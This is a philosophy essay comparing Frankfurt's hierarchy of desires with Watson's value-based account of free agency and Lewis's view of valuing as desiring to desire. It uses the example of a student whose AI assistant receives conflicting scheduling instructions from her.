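# Watson's and Bratman's alternatives to Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

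## Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires and the question it leaves

When a person wants two incompatible things, philosophers of action ask which want is hers in the sense that matters for autonomy, or governing her own life. Both are hers in the sense that she is the one who has them. But a smoker who is trying to quit may well describe the craving as something that happens to her and the wish to stop as what she really wants. A theory of autonomy has to say what, if anything, makes that description true.

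Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known modern account of what makes a desire a person's own in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He held that a desire is her own when she has a higher-order desire for it to move her. Gary Watson, who reprinted the essay beside his reply in *Free Will* (1982), argued that it depends instead on what she values. Michael Bratman later argued that it depends on the plans and policies by which she organises her life over time.

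The question now has a practical version, because people hand part of their planning to software. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) applies Frankfurt's ideas to people who use AI assistants. It borrows a definition of an assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf, in line with her expectations. The definition becomes unclear when the user has given two conflicting instructions, because somebody then has to decide which one represents what she really wants.

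### Desires about desires

Frankfurt starts from the difference between persons and other creatures. Many animals want things and choose between them, and some appear to deliberate, but Frankfurt thought only human beings also want to have, or not to have, particular desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drink. A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a drink. Frankfurt calls a higher-order desire second-order when its object is a first-order desire.

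Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly. A person may want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that she wants it, or while sincerely believing that she does not. We therefore learn rather little about what someone will do from knowing what she wants to do. So Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for a person's effective desire, the one that moves her, or would move her, all the way to action. Her will can differ even from her settled intention, since she may firmly intend to do one thing but do another because a rival desire is stronger.

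Two of Frankfurt's examples show that second-order desires come in different kinds. A physician who treats drug addicts believes that he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like, so he wants to desire the drug. He does not want to take it, and may even make sure that he could not get it if the craving came. Another man wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be what actually moves him. Frankfurt argues that this man must already want to concentrate, because he could not coherently want that desire to be his motive while lacking it, though he may not end up acting on it. Only the second man has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt considers second-order volitions essential to being a person.

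Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. All nonhuman animals that have desires are wantons, as are very young children, and adults sometimes act wantonly. Despite the name, a wanton need not be impulsive. It may reason well about how to get what it wants, and may delay acting while it does so, but it has no preference about which of its desires should prevail.

Frankfurt requires very little of second-order volitions. They need not express a moral view, and a person may form them capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. They are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Much of the later argument is about whether such preferences can settle where a person stands.

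### The three addicts

The essay's most famous characters are three drug addicts with the same physiological condition, whose craving none of them can resist.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, without success. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain be the one that moves him to act. By forming this volition, Frankfurt writes, he identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws himself from the craving. To identify with a desire, in this sense, is to stand behind it, so that acting on it counts as one's own doing. This lets Frankfurt make sense of the addict's complaint, which otherwise sounds confused, that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. Although the craving is plainly a fact about him, he has refused to stand behind it.

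The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, so he will be partly frustrated whichever he acts on. But he doesn't care which desire moves him to act. Even calling him neutral would be wrong, because that would suggest that he had considered the two desires and found them equally acceptable.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denies that his will is free, because his desire for the drug will be effective whether or not he wants it to be. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, since his desire is effective both because he is addicted and because he wants it to move him.

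That verdict depends on separating freedom of action from freedom of the will. Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants, and freedom of the will, by analogy, is the freedom to have the will one wants. An animal that can run wherever it likes has freedom of action but not freedom of the will. If a door locks behind someone without her knowing, she loses freedom of action but may still form her desires and make up her mind as freely as before. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to move him. The wanton lacks it by default, because he has no preference about which desire moves him. Freedom of the will doesn't require struggle, since some people want to be kind and are kind without forethought or effort, and Frankfurt thinks they enjoy free will as much as those who have to work for it.

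### What the hierarchy explains, and what it leaves open

Frankfurt needed the second level to explain how a person can fail to govern herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) contrasts such a person with a president whose army dictates which laws he must approve. The army can bully the president because they are separate parties, each with its own power. There is no second party inside a single person, so if her own desire moves her, it is hard to see how she could fail to be in charge.

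Frankfurt's hierarchy allows for two standpoints within one person. What a person wants her will to be represents her, and a first-order desire that prevails against it is external to her in the relevant sense, however deep-seated it is. This explains how she can lack freedom of the will even when nobody is interfering with her. It also gives her a reason to care about that freedom, since she wants it and is frustrated without it. Frankfurt regarded the account as neutral on whether prior causes determine everything people do.

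Frankfurt's account faces a difficulty because second-order desires are still desires. He concedes that people can be conflicted, ambivalent and self-deceived about them, just as they can about their desires for drink or drugs. He also concedes that there is no theoretical limit to the number of orders. A person can ask whether she wants to have her second-order volition, and then whether she wants to have that further desire. If first-order desires need endorsement at a second level, second-order desires would seem to need it at a third.

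Frankfurt's answer in 1971 was that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily, by identifying herself decisively with a first-order desire. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. The man in the earlier example wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly insist that the question does not arise, because he has already decided that no further question remains. This plausibly describes a man who has made up his mind, but it relies entirely on decisiveness, and the essay leaves it unclear whether a decisive commitment is another desire or something of a different kind, such as a judgment or a decision. Watson objected that higher-order desires have no special authority unless the person already identifies with them, in which case identification cannot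 consist in having them.

Frankfurt's hierarchy leaves open what gives any attitude the authority to represent the person who has it. Replacing higher-order desires with a better candidate does not answer that question. In *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Whittingham asks of every theory that picks out a privileged part of the self, including Watson's, how that part exerts authority over the rest. Bratman's theory, which gives the privileged role to policies, seems to need an answer too.

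### Autonomy, liberty and moral responsibility

Autonomy here means self-government, so a person acts autonomously when the motives that move her are her own. She has liberty when she is able to act on her motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) makes roughly this distinction. It defines liberty, which it calls "freedom", as the ability to act without constraint and, on some accounts, with enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. A prisoner who longs to go home has little liberty, but the longing may still be her own.

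Autonomy can describe a whole person or one part of her conduct. Some addicted smokers, for example, are autonomous people in general but helpless about cigarettes. Theories of autonomy tend to combine conditions of competence, such as rational thought and self-control, with conditions of authenticity, which concern whether a motive is really the person's own. Frankfurt's hierarchy is a proposal about authenticity. Its central word is "identifying", and according to the same entry, identifying with a desire can mean merely acknowledging that one has it or approving of it. Acknowledgment is too weak, since the unwilling addict can admit that the craving is part of him. Full approval seems too strong, because people have many traits that are authentically theirs but that they don't altogether like. "Standing behind" a desire falls somewhere between acknowledgment and full approval, and the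 theories disagree about where.

Moral responsibility is also distinct from autonomy. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), treats a responsible agent as an appropriate target for responses such as resentment and gratitude. He argues that an autonomous agent must be responsible, but that a responsible agent need not be autonomous, because autonomy also requires listening to one's own voice. A person who gives in to weakness of will, and acts against what she herself thinks defensible, can still act freely enough to be held to account. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, someone who cannot tell right from wrong may govern herself perfectly well and yet not be to blame for the wrong she does.

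Frankfurt's 1971 essay was about freedom of the will and the kind of free action that moral responsibility requires, not about autonomy. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, describes how writers on autonomy adopted it as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin had meanwhile built a similar hierarchy for autonomy itself. He later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desires, requiring only that she be able to ask whether she does. Fischer thinks that Frankfurt's minimal idea of identification suits responsibility better than autonomy. If he is right, some objections to the hierarchy are objections to using it as an account of autonomy, which Frankfurt did not originally intend.

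### The thesis case

An example will help compare the theories. A graduate student named Dana tells her AI assistant on Sunday that weekday evenings are for her thesis and that it should not help her plan anything else then. On Wednesday she asks it to book her a ticket to a concert that night.

Dana did something ordinary on Sunday. *Autonomy and Ulysses Arrangements* (Radoilska, 2012) describes someone who books a cinema ticket on Tuesday for the coming weekend. If this is a real plan and not just a fallback, the person has committed to going and to resisting foreseeable alternatives, such as staying at home. Radoilska discusses the example alongside Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. Dana's arrangement is looser than his, because nothing restrains her and the assistant can book the ticket. Her instruction also covers an indefinite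 number of evenings, while the cinema-goer's plan covers only one.

In Frankfurt's terms, Dana has two first-order desires that she cannot both satisfy on Wednesday. Her Sunday instruction is evidence of some further attitude towards them, but we cannot tell from the words alone whether she was expressing a second-order volition, a judgment about what is worth doing, an intention about how to spend her evenings, or all three. We also cannot tell from the Wednesday request whether or how that attitude has since changed. The assistant could receive the same two messages in each of the following variants.

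1. Dana still thinks that the evening should go to the thesis. Her desire for the concert is the stronger one, and she asks for the ticket anyway.

2. Dana now judges that the concert is the better way to spend the evening. She made the same judgment on past evenings, and later regretted going out.

3. Dana gave the instruction eight months ago and has not revisited it. She no longer sees the point of the thesis.

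4. Dana thinks that the thesis and her music are equally worthwhile, and she made the rule to settle the choice between them. She still thinks them equal on Wednesday, and she now wants to switch to music, starting with the concert.

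## Watson's view that free action follows what a person values

In the first variant of the thesis case, Dana asks for a concert ticket while still thinking that she should spend the evening on her thesis. Nobody is forcing her, and she sends the message on purpose, because she wants to go. If freedom is the ability to do what one wants, she seems entirely free, but so does an addict who reaches for the drug.

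Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, tried to explain how an intentional act could be unfree. He accepted the familiar definition of freedom as the ability to do what one wants, but saw that it leads to a puzzle. If someone does something intentionally, she must have been able to do it at the time, so by this definition she was free to do it. Every intentional act would then be free, and calling an act free would add nothing to calling it intentional. Yet people often say that someone acting from an addiction, a mania or a phobia is not in control of what she does, even when she does it intentionally.

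The puzzle mattered because the definition had been used by many compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. Isaiah Berlin asked how they could justify holding ordinary people responsible while excusing kleptomaniacs, since both do what they want.

Watson's solution was to distinguish two meanings of "what one most wants". It can mean the object of one's strongest desire, where strength is measured by what one does, or it can mean what one most values. In an unfree act, a person is unable to get what she most values because she follows her strongest desire, so the obstacle is her own will. Watson wanted to show only that compatibilists could use the familiar definition without treating kleptomaniacs as free. He was not defending compatibilism itself, which he thought might fail on other grounds.

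### Reason in Hume and in Plato

The solution works only if valuing something differs from desiring it strongly. Watson explained the difference by contrasting David Hume's and Plato's accounts of practical reasoning.

Hume thought that reason discovers what is true and false. A person can use it to work out how to achieve her ends, but not to determine which ends to have. Plato thought that reason also judges what is good, and that to judge a thing good is already to want it. For Plato, then, reason is itself a source of motivation. Appetite is another source, and it can move a person towards things she doesn't think good at all.

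Watson restated the contrast in terms of decision theory. A decision theorist assigns a value to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results to get the action's expected desirability. Suppose Dana gives a finished chapter a value of 10, a night of music 5, and an unproductive evening at her desk 0. She thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing the chapter if she stays in, and the band is certain to play. Staying in scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the concert scores 5. On Hume's picture, reason estimates the probabilities and does the multiplication, and it would do the same if Dana had given the music 10 and the chapter 5. On Plato's picture, reason also sets the values.

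Watson took from Plato only the modest claim that people have sources of motivation independent of their values. He said that one cannot tell a value from a mere desire by its object. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. The difference lies in where the want comes from and what part it plays among her other ends. Appetites and emotions produce desires that arise and persist whatever she judges to be good. Even an appetite she cultivated deliberately no longer depends on her approval once she has it, which Watson compared to jumping from an aeroplane.

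Watson denied that the distinction sets reason permanently against appetite. Many activities are valuable to people only because they have appetites. Most of us would regret a life in which tasteless capsules removed hunger and supplied all our nourishment, because we think it good to have the appetite as well as to satisfy it. Watson thought that satisfying appetites might even be the most worthwhile part of someone's life, and he insisted only that appetite and judgment can diverge.

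### Desire without value, and desire out of proportion to value

Wanting and valuing diverge most sharply when a person wants something she does not value at all. Watson imagined a squash player who, while losing humiliatingly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson said the same of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath.

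Watson thought that a person could be as estranged from a lasting desire as from a passing impulse. He described a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. This man sees no reason for sexual activity, so he thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Another man may feel the same desires but choose celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him. He still sees some value in sex, so he thinks he loses something by abstaining, but he values the celibate life more.

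Watson considered the reply that any desire gives a person some reason to satisfy it, since frustration is unpleasant and distracting. He agreed, but pointed out that this is a reason to get rid of the desire, which a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do equally well. When we value something, we want the thing itself and not just relief from wanting it. He also conceded that lasting desires for objects that have no merit at all may be rare. Even the man who blames the devil for his sexual desires might have to admit that sex would be pleasant, although Watson doubted whether it would be, given the man's anxiety, and whether pleasure in a worthless object is good.

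His theory doesn't depend on such extreme cases. More often, a person values what she desires, but desires it more strongly than its value to her warrants. Dana values concerts, but she thinks working on her thesis is a better use of this evening, even though she wants to go to the concert more.

### The valuational and motivational systems

Watson described this divergence as a mismatch between two systems. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, produces her judgment of what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her to act. The two overlap a good deal, because a person who values something also wants it. They are in harmony to the extent that the considerations that determine her judgment also determine what she does.

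The table ranks the options open to the squash player and to Dana, assuming that he hits his opponent and she goes to the concert.

| Person | Option | Rank by value | Rank by strength of motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squash player | Play on fairly | 1 | 2 |
| Squash player | Concede the match | 2 | 3 |
| Squash player | Hit the opponent | No value | 1 |
| Dana | Work on the thesis | 1 | 2 |
| Dana | Go to the concert | 2 | 1 |

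In both cases, the person is most motivated to do something other than what they value most. If they were unable to do otherwise, they acted unfreely in Watson's sense. Someone whose rankings by motivation and by value always matched would be perfectly free. Watson thought that only God, as traditionally conceived, could be, because God's judgment is the sole source of his motivation. Nonhuman animals also have a single source of motivation, appetite and perhaps passion, but they have no values for it to conflict with. Human beings are free in some respects and not in others.

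Watson used this to answer Berlin. We think of the kleptomaniac as unfree because his desire to steal operates more or less independently of his judgment. It does not matter whether prior causes determined the desire, and Watson remarked that it might even arise at random.

But the rankings cannot show that either person was unable to do what he or she valued most. Dana could probably have stayed at home. If so, she was weak-willed, and most people would distinguish her from someone acting under a compulsion. Watson admitted in a footnote that his distinction does not mark this difference, and said elsewhere in the essay that he still needed an argument to show that unfree agents cannot get what they value. He returned to the problem in his next paper on the subject. According to Perring's review of Watson's collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, Watson concluded that calling someone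 weak-willed is partly a normative claim that she has fallen short of the self-control we can reasonably expect of people.

The gap is most serious if one treats the theory as an account of moral responsibility. Gorman, in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, imagines a murderer who enjoys killing as a hobby but decides one morning that going to the gym fits his values better. He then gives in and goes on a killing spree. He acts against his own judgment, but he is plainly to blame. Gorman proposes a much weaker condition than Watson's, on which an action is attributable to a person if she would, on reflection, approve at least minimally of being moved by the motive behind it. By this test the murderer is responsible, because he gave some weight to his desire to kill.

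Gorman's test separates Dana in the table, who sees something good in the concert, from the squash player, if he would not approve even slightly of being moved by his urge. That distinction seems sensible, but it is not the same as the one between weakness and compulsion. The player might easily have restrained himself, while an addict who sees some good in the pleasure of the drug might be quite unable to. Watson's view is more defensible as an account of autonomy, which, as Fischer argued, responsibility does not require.

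### Values as what a person would defend in a cool moment

The argument so far assumes that we can tell what someone values. Watson thought this was hard to explain without circularity. Behaviour is a poor guide, since people pursue both what they value and what they merely desire. He therefore defined a person's values as the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life".

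Watson thought that everyone has some long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend, but he called the idea that most people have a complete plan of life ready to recite something of a fiction. A person also cannot make something a value just by professing it. If it never inclined her to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that she did not value it.

Watson himself raised two difficulties that the definition only partly resolves. One is that a desire may temporarily influence a person's evaluations, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while she has the desire. This differs from thinking that it is good to eat when one is hungry, which a person can still think after a large meal. When a desire influences her evaluation, she judges before and afterwards that its object is not worth pursuing in those circumstances, even for someone who feels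 the desire. When calm, she is likely to regret the influence and think that she should guard against such desires. Alcohol and other drugs can have a similar effect.

Dana is in this position in the second variant, where she judges on Wednesday that the concert is the better choice, as she did on past evenings she came to regret. Watson's two descriptions of her values seem to conflict here. If her valuational system is whatever produces her all-things-considered judgment about what to do, it favours the concert on Wednesday, and she acts freely in going. If her values are what she would defend in a cool moment, they favour the thesis. Watson acknowledged that such cases raise problems about identifying a person's values, but did not say how to solve them.

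The obvious repair is to give priority to what Dana judges in a cool moment, but this requires a way to recognise such a moment without already knowing her values. She may feel perfectly calm on Wednesday afternoon. Her regret on past Thursdays is some evidence that her earlier judgment was distorted, but being tired and guilty the next morning can distort judgment too.

The other difficulty is that attitudes people acquire from their upbringing can sound exactly like values. Someone who has learned to think of divorce as wicked may say so and feel guilty at the thought of it, although she sees no justification for staying in her own marriage. Another person may feel guilty about moving away from her family without judging that she has a duty to stay. Watson classed these attitudes with the appetites because they persist independently of the person's judgment. In Freudian terms, he said,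 a person can be as dissociated from the super-ego as from the id, and may sometimes judge in favor of the id.

The cool-moment test works well for these examples. When the woman thinks calmly about her marriage, she finds nothing to say for her aversion to divorce, so it isn't one of her values. Similarly, in Dana's third variant, if she no longer sees the point of the thesis, feeling guilty about a night out doesn't show that she still values it. But the test works only when upbringing and judgment conflict. Suppose a woman's upbringing has also shaped her judgment, and she can defend lifelong marriage calmly and at length. By Watson's definition she values it, however she came to do so. Critics who think that a person's history affects her autonomy will find his definition too generous. Frankfurt would not have sided with them, since he too thought that a person's present attitudes matter,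 not how she acquired them.

### Watson's case against second-order volitions

Watson thought his view resembled Frankfurt's in that both explain unfree action by dividing a person's motives into kinds. But Frankfurt divided them by order, while Watson divided them by source and argued that order was the wrong thing to look at.

Watson's argument uses Frankfurt's notion of a wanton, a creature that doesn't care which of its desires prevails. Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. The unwilling addict, for example, wants his desire to refrain to prevail, but he might also have some wish to be the reckless sort of man whom craving carries away. He would then have two conflicting second-order volitions, and nothing in Frankfurt's definition guarantees that he cares which one prevails. If he doesn't, he is as indifferent at the second level as the wanton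 addict is at the first, and it would be odd to say that either volition determines where he stands. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires.

Adding another level of desires does not help, because a person can be just as indifferent to those. Frankfurt had already answered that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire ends the series. Watson thought this reply either lame or self-defeating. If such a commitment just means refusing to consider higher orders, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means something more, that further element explains why the desire is the person's own, and second-order desires are unnecessary because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action.

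Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed deliberation. In Frankfurt's account, a person decides which of her existing desires she wants to act on. But people often come to value things they did not want before. Someone who hears of a job abroad may conclude that it is worth taking, and begin to want it only as a result. She is deliberating about what to do rather than about herself or her desires.

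Watson did not deny that people have second-order volitions, but he thought they usually follow from judgments about action. The reasons that persuade the unwilling addict not to take the drug are also reasons to want his desire to refrain to be effective. So the addict has the second-order volition because he already sides with abstaining, and Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards.

Adrian Piper thinks Watson went too far here. In a note to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she objects that one reason for an action is surely that it suits the kind of person one aspires to be, so practical questions are partly about oneself. This is true of some decisions, such as whether to forgive someone. But Watson can treat an ideal of character as one more thing a person values. He claimed only that people do not usually begin by asking which of their desires they want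 to be effective.

### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt returned to the regress in his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness". According to Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt conceded that his earlier talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" but denied that stopping had to be arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking forever, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, it's sensible to stop. Similarly, someone may stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt, and by deciding on a desire she makes it fully her own.

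Holton (2009), in lecture notes titled *Identification*, points out that the comparison suits only part of what Frankfurt needed. It fits a person who has found no conflict, but not someone torn between two desires, who has to embrace one and reject the other. Repeating the calculation would not help her, since she has no earlier result to confirm. Holton adds that a person could decide for A over B, B over C and C over A, so a series of decisions need not leave her with a consistent position.

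Another problem with the reply is that Frankfurt never analysed these decisions as desires. Holton remarks that the resulting model looks more like Bratman's. Accepting the reply also means accepting much of Watson's argument that, if decisive commitment explains why a desire is one's own, the hierarchy does not.

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt held instead that identification depends on being satisfied with one's higher-order desires. Satisfaction is a condition of the whole mind in which the person has no tendency to change how things are with her, rather than a further desire or decision. Because it is not another attitude, it needs no endorsement from a still higher one, which stops the regress. It is doubtful that satisfaction also explains authority. Peeters objects that it is too weak and fits poorly with Frankfurt's own emphasis on persons as active. A person may have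 no tendency to change because she is content or because she is worn out.

Frankfurt came to accept something close to this consequence. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, describes identification as the default condition of the mind. People go along with most of their desires without noticing, and when they do consent to one, it may be in weary resignation. They push a desire away only when it is objectionable, and then they give it no place in their order of preferences. Frankfurt wrote that merely having a desire gives a person a problem, not a reason. His example of a father with a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill a son he loves closely resembles Watson's example of the mother at the bath. Both philosophers say that the parent has no reason to act on the desire, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh.

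Frankfurt and Watson still disagreed about the source of this authority. Frankfurt located it in the will, especially in what a person loves, while Watson located it in the person's judgment of what is good. In a reply to Watson that Holton summarises, Frankfurt insisted that to identify with a desire is to accept it, which doesn't require approving of it or thinking it important. This seems to me his best point against Watson if it is put in terms of ordinary life, where people identify with many small desires that they have never evaluated. Watson granted in 1987 that a person may fully embrace doing something that she does not think best.

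Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, suggests why the two sides can seem to be addressing different questions. He thinks that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's concern moved from the ownership of desires as a condition for moral appraisal to wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. An undivided mind may be good to have, but it doesn't follow that everything in it has the authority Watson asked about.

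### Whether values escape the same objection

The objection can also be raised against Watson. If a person can ask why she should care about her second-order desires, she can presumably ask why she should care about her values. Watson answered that a person's valuational system makes up her standpoint, the point of view from which she judges the world, and that she cannot coherently dissociate herself from all of it.

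To dissociate oneself from an end or principle is to disclaim it, and once a person has sincerely disclaimed it, it is no longer one of her values. But she can disclaim it only from the standpoint of other ends and principles that she still accepts. So she can reject any of her values, but she cannot reject all of them together without giving up every standpoint and with it, Watson said, her identity as an agent. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, defends a similar view with the image of Neurath's boat, whose crew must repair it at sea and can replace any plank only while standing on others.

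This does identify a real difference between values and second-order desires. A person can have a second-order desire and not care whether it prevails. It is much harder to see how she could judge that staying at home is the thing for her to do, all things considered, and have no view about whether to stay, because making that judgment already means taking a side.

Still, the argument establishes less than Watson needed. It shows that an agent must have some values, but not that each of them represents where she stands. Watson allowed that a standpoint can be incomplete or contain conflicts the agent cannot resolve, and he was inclined to think that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint at all. A person can also judge something valuable without making it part of his own life. Mitchell-Yellin's example is someone who thinks a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile,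 but not for him. He proposes, plausibly, that a person's standpoint includes only the judgments that go with her actual commitments, which means that judging something valuable is not enough to make it part of her standpoint.

Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, argues that without an independent test of rational values, Watson has merely shifted the regress from desires to values. She agrees with him that Frankfurt's stopping point is arbitrary, and remarks that being too tired to evaluate oneself further gives no authority to the desires at which one stops. But she thinks that Watson's own stopping point begs the question. Saying that a person's values define a "defensible" life suggests that they need no further defence, but calling them defensible does not make them so. Piper imagines someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon, and asks what prevents it from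 defining the good, fulfilling and defensible life for her.

Watson can concede some of this without much loss to his view. A theory of autonomy must account for what the howler values, but not for whether howling at the moon is worth doing. If she would calmly and sincerely defend her howling, Watson can accept that it is one of her values and that she howls freely, even if he thinks it is a waste of time. But he cannot rely on the word "defensible" to show that her values have an authority that her desires lack.

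Watson says that people have two independent sources of motivation, reason and desire, and he assumes that a person is to be identified with her reason when the two conflict. Piper's more fundamental objection is to this assumption. She argues that someone who acts on a desire that her reason condemns still envisages the result, intends it and works to bring it about. Piper concludes that whichever source is moving a person expresses her self for the moment, even if that source is desire.

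If Piper is right, however, the original puzzle returns, because an addict who takes the drug against his own judgment would be expressing himself as fully as one who takes it gladly, and a person's own will could never obstruct her intentional acts. Anyone who thinks the unwilling addict's complaint makes sense has to reject Piper's conclusion. That is a good reason to look for something in a person that can represent her own view against her strongest desire, and her judgment of what is worth doing is a natural candidate. It does not show that judgment is the right candidate, or even that it differs in kind from the attitudes Frankfurt described, since David Lewis later argued that to value something just is to want to want it.

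## Whether valuing is a desire about one's own desires

Watson's case against Frankfurt assumes that valuing something differs from having a higher-order desire. He argued that a person might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, so having one does not settle which desires she identifies with. If values were themselves second-order desires, she could be just as indifferent to her values, and Watson's valuational system would simply be the upper level of Frankfurt's hierarchy.

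Watson's and Frankfurt's views are easy to combine. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) holds that an agent endorses a desire when she wants it to lead her to act and has no higher-order aversion to wanting this. She acts freely when she endorses the desires that move her, and the same endorsement explains what she values. If that is right, "she did what she valued" and "she did what she wanted to be moved to do" describe the same fact, so Watson's and Frankfurt's views do not conflict.

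### Lewis's argument

David Lewis defended the reduction in 1989, in his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*. He wanted to explain what it is for something to be a value. In his summary for the 1999 reprint, he says that something of the appropriate kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that these are conditions of imaginative acquaintance, in which we have properly imagined the thing. The definition turns facts about value into facts about human psychology only if we can say what valuing is without mentioning value.

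Lewis considered whether valuing might be a feeling, a belief or a desire. He quickly ruled out feelings because what people feel about the things they value varies too much. A woman who values a friendship may feel delight one day and exasperation the next.

Lewis also rejected the view that valuing is a belief. The obvious candidate is the belief that the thing is valuable, but Kubala (2017) reports in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* that Lewis saw that this threatens to be circular unless we can explain what believing something valuable consists in. Lewis also thought that valuing is by nature a favourable attitude. If it were only a belief about a thing, we could in principle value the thing while being indifferent to it or even opposing it.

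Desire was the remaining candidate, but Lewis showed that valuing something can't simply be desiring it, because a thoughtful addict may desire a euphoric daze without valuing it. The addict objects to more than the costs and risks. He hates himself for desiring something he does not value at all, and he wants to be rid of the desire. He does not desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, though he wishes he did. His first-order desires fail to match his values, but his second-order desires match them exactly, so Lewis concluded that to value something is to desire to desire it.

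This addict resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that Frankfurt's already wants to refrain, while Lewis's can value sobriety without yet wanting it. Watson would presumably object, since he thought a person who values something also wants it. Lewis's requirement is also weaker than Frankfurt's because a person need only want to have the desire, whereas someone with a second-order volition wants the desire to move her to act.

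Lewis could still explain why values usually affect what people do. As Nolan puts it, someone who does not desire what she values at least wants to desire it, and if her desires change to match that wish, she will pursue what she values. Because the connection is indirect, it allows for the addict, whose desires have not changed in this way.

Lewis stopped at the second order, although people can have third-order desires too. The natural defence is that a third-order desire looks like a wish to value something, which a person can have without valuing it yet. A man who envies his friends' love of opera may wish he valued opera, but he would not claim that he already does.

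### Objections to the reduction

Michael Smith, another contributor to the symposium, objected that the choice of order is arbitrary. If valuing is higher-order desire, it is unclear why it should be second-order desire rather than third-order desire, or desire of the highest order a person has. These are all desires and differ only in their objects.

The opera example does not really answer him. The envious man might simply wish he wanted to go to the opera, which is a second-order desire, and we would still hesitate to say he values opera. So the intuition that counted against third-order desires seems to count against second-order ones as well.

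Smith also argued that evaluative judgments vary in more ways than desires do. Dana might be almost certain that an evening of music is worth a little, and only fairly confident that her thesis is worth a great deal. These judgments differ in how confident she is and in how much value she sees, and they may also differ in how well they would survive new information. A desire varies only in its strength and in how that strength changes over time. Lewis has two desires to work with, so he could let the strength of the second-order desire represent Dana's confidence, and the strength of the desire she wants to have represent the importance of its object. But nothing in his theory favours this assignment over the reverse.

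A different objection is that people can want a desire for reasons that have nothing to do with the worth of its object. Frankfurt's physician, for example, wanted to feel an addict's craving in order to treat addicts better. By Lewis's definition he values the drug, but he plainly doesn't. Similarly, a convalescent might want to want pudding because the return of her sweet tooth would show that the treatment is working. She need not see anything good in pudding, even if, as some philosophers would argue, anything that gives her a reason to want the desire also gives her a reason to desire pudding.

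Restricting the account to non-instrumental second-order desires, in which the person wants the desire for its own sake, deals with the physician and the convalescent but excludes too much. Someone who values learning Greek may want her enthusiasm to last only because she will not learn Greek without it. Her second-order desire is instrumental, yet she still values learning Greek. She differs from the convalescent in that she wants the desire because she values its object, so we need to know what she values before we can tell which of her second-order desires to count.

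Gilbert Harman, in "Desired Desires" (1993), raised the more basic point that people can value things without thinking about their desires. A gardener who values her roses thinks about soil and greenfly, and may never have considered whether she wants to go on wanting healthy roses. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, quote Harman's view that valuing is a particular kind of desiring, although he admitted he could not say which kind. So one can doubt that valuing is a higher-order desire and still think it is some sort of desire.

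The only evidence that the gardener has the second-order desire is that she values the roses. A defender of Lewis might say that she has the desire without being aware of it, and Frankfurt allowed for such desires. If asked, she would probably say that she was glad to care about her roses, but the natural explanation of that answer is that she thinks they are worth caring about. Watson had said much the same about the unwilling addict. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, reaches a similarly negative conclusion about how people judge what belongs to someone's true self.

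### Valuing as judging good

Smith proposed that valuing something is believing it valuable. He avoided the circle that worried Lewis by explaining the belief in other terms. According to Jahn and Beck, he took believing something valuable to be believing that we have a normative reason for it, a consideration that really counts in its favour and not just a motive for pursuing it.

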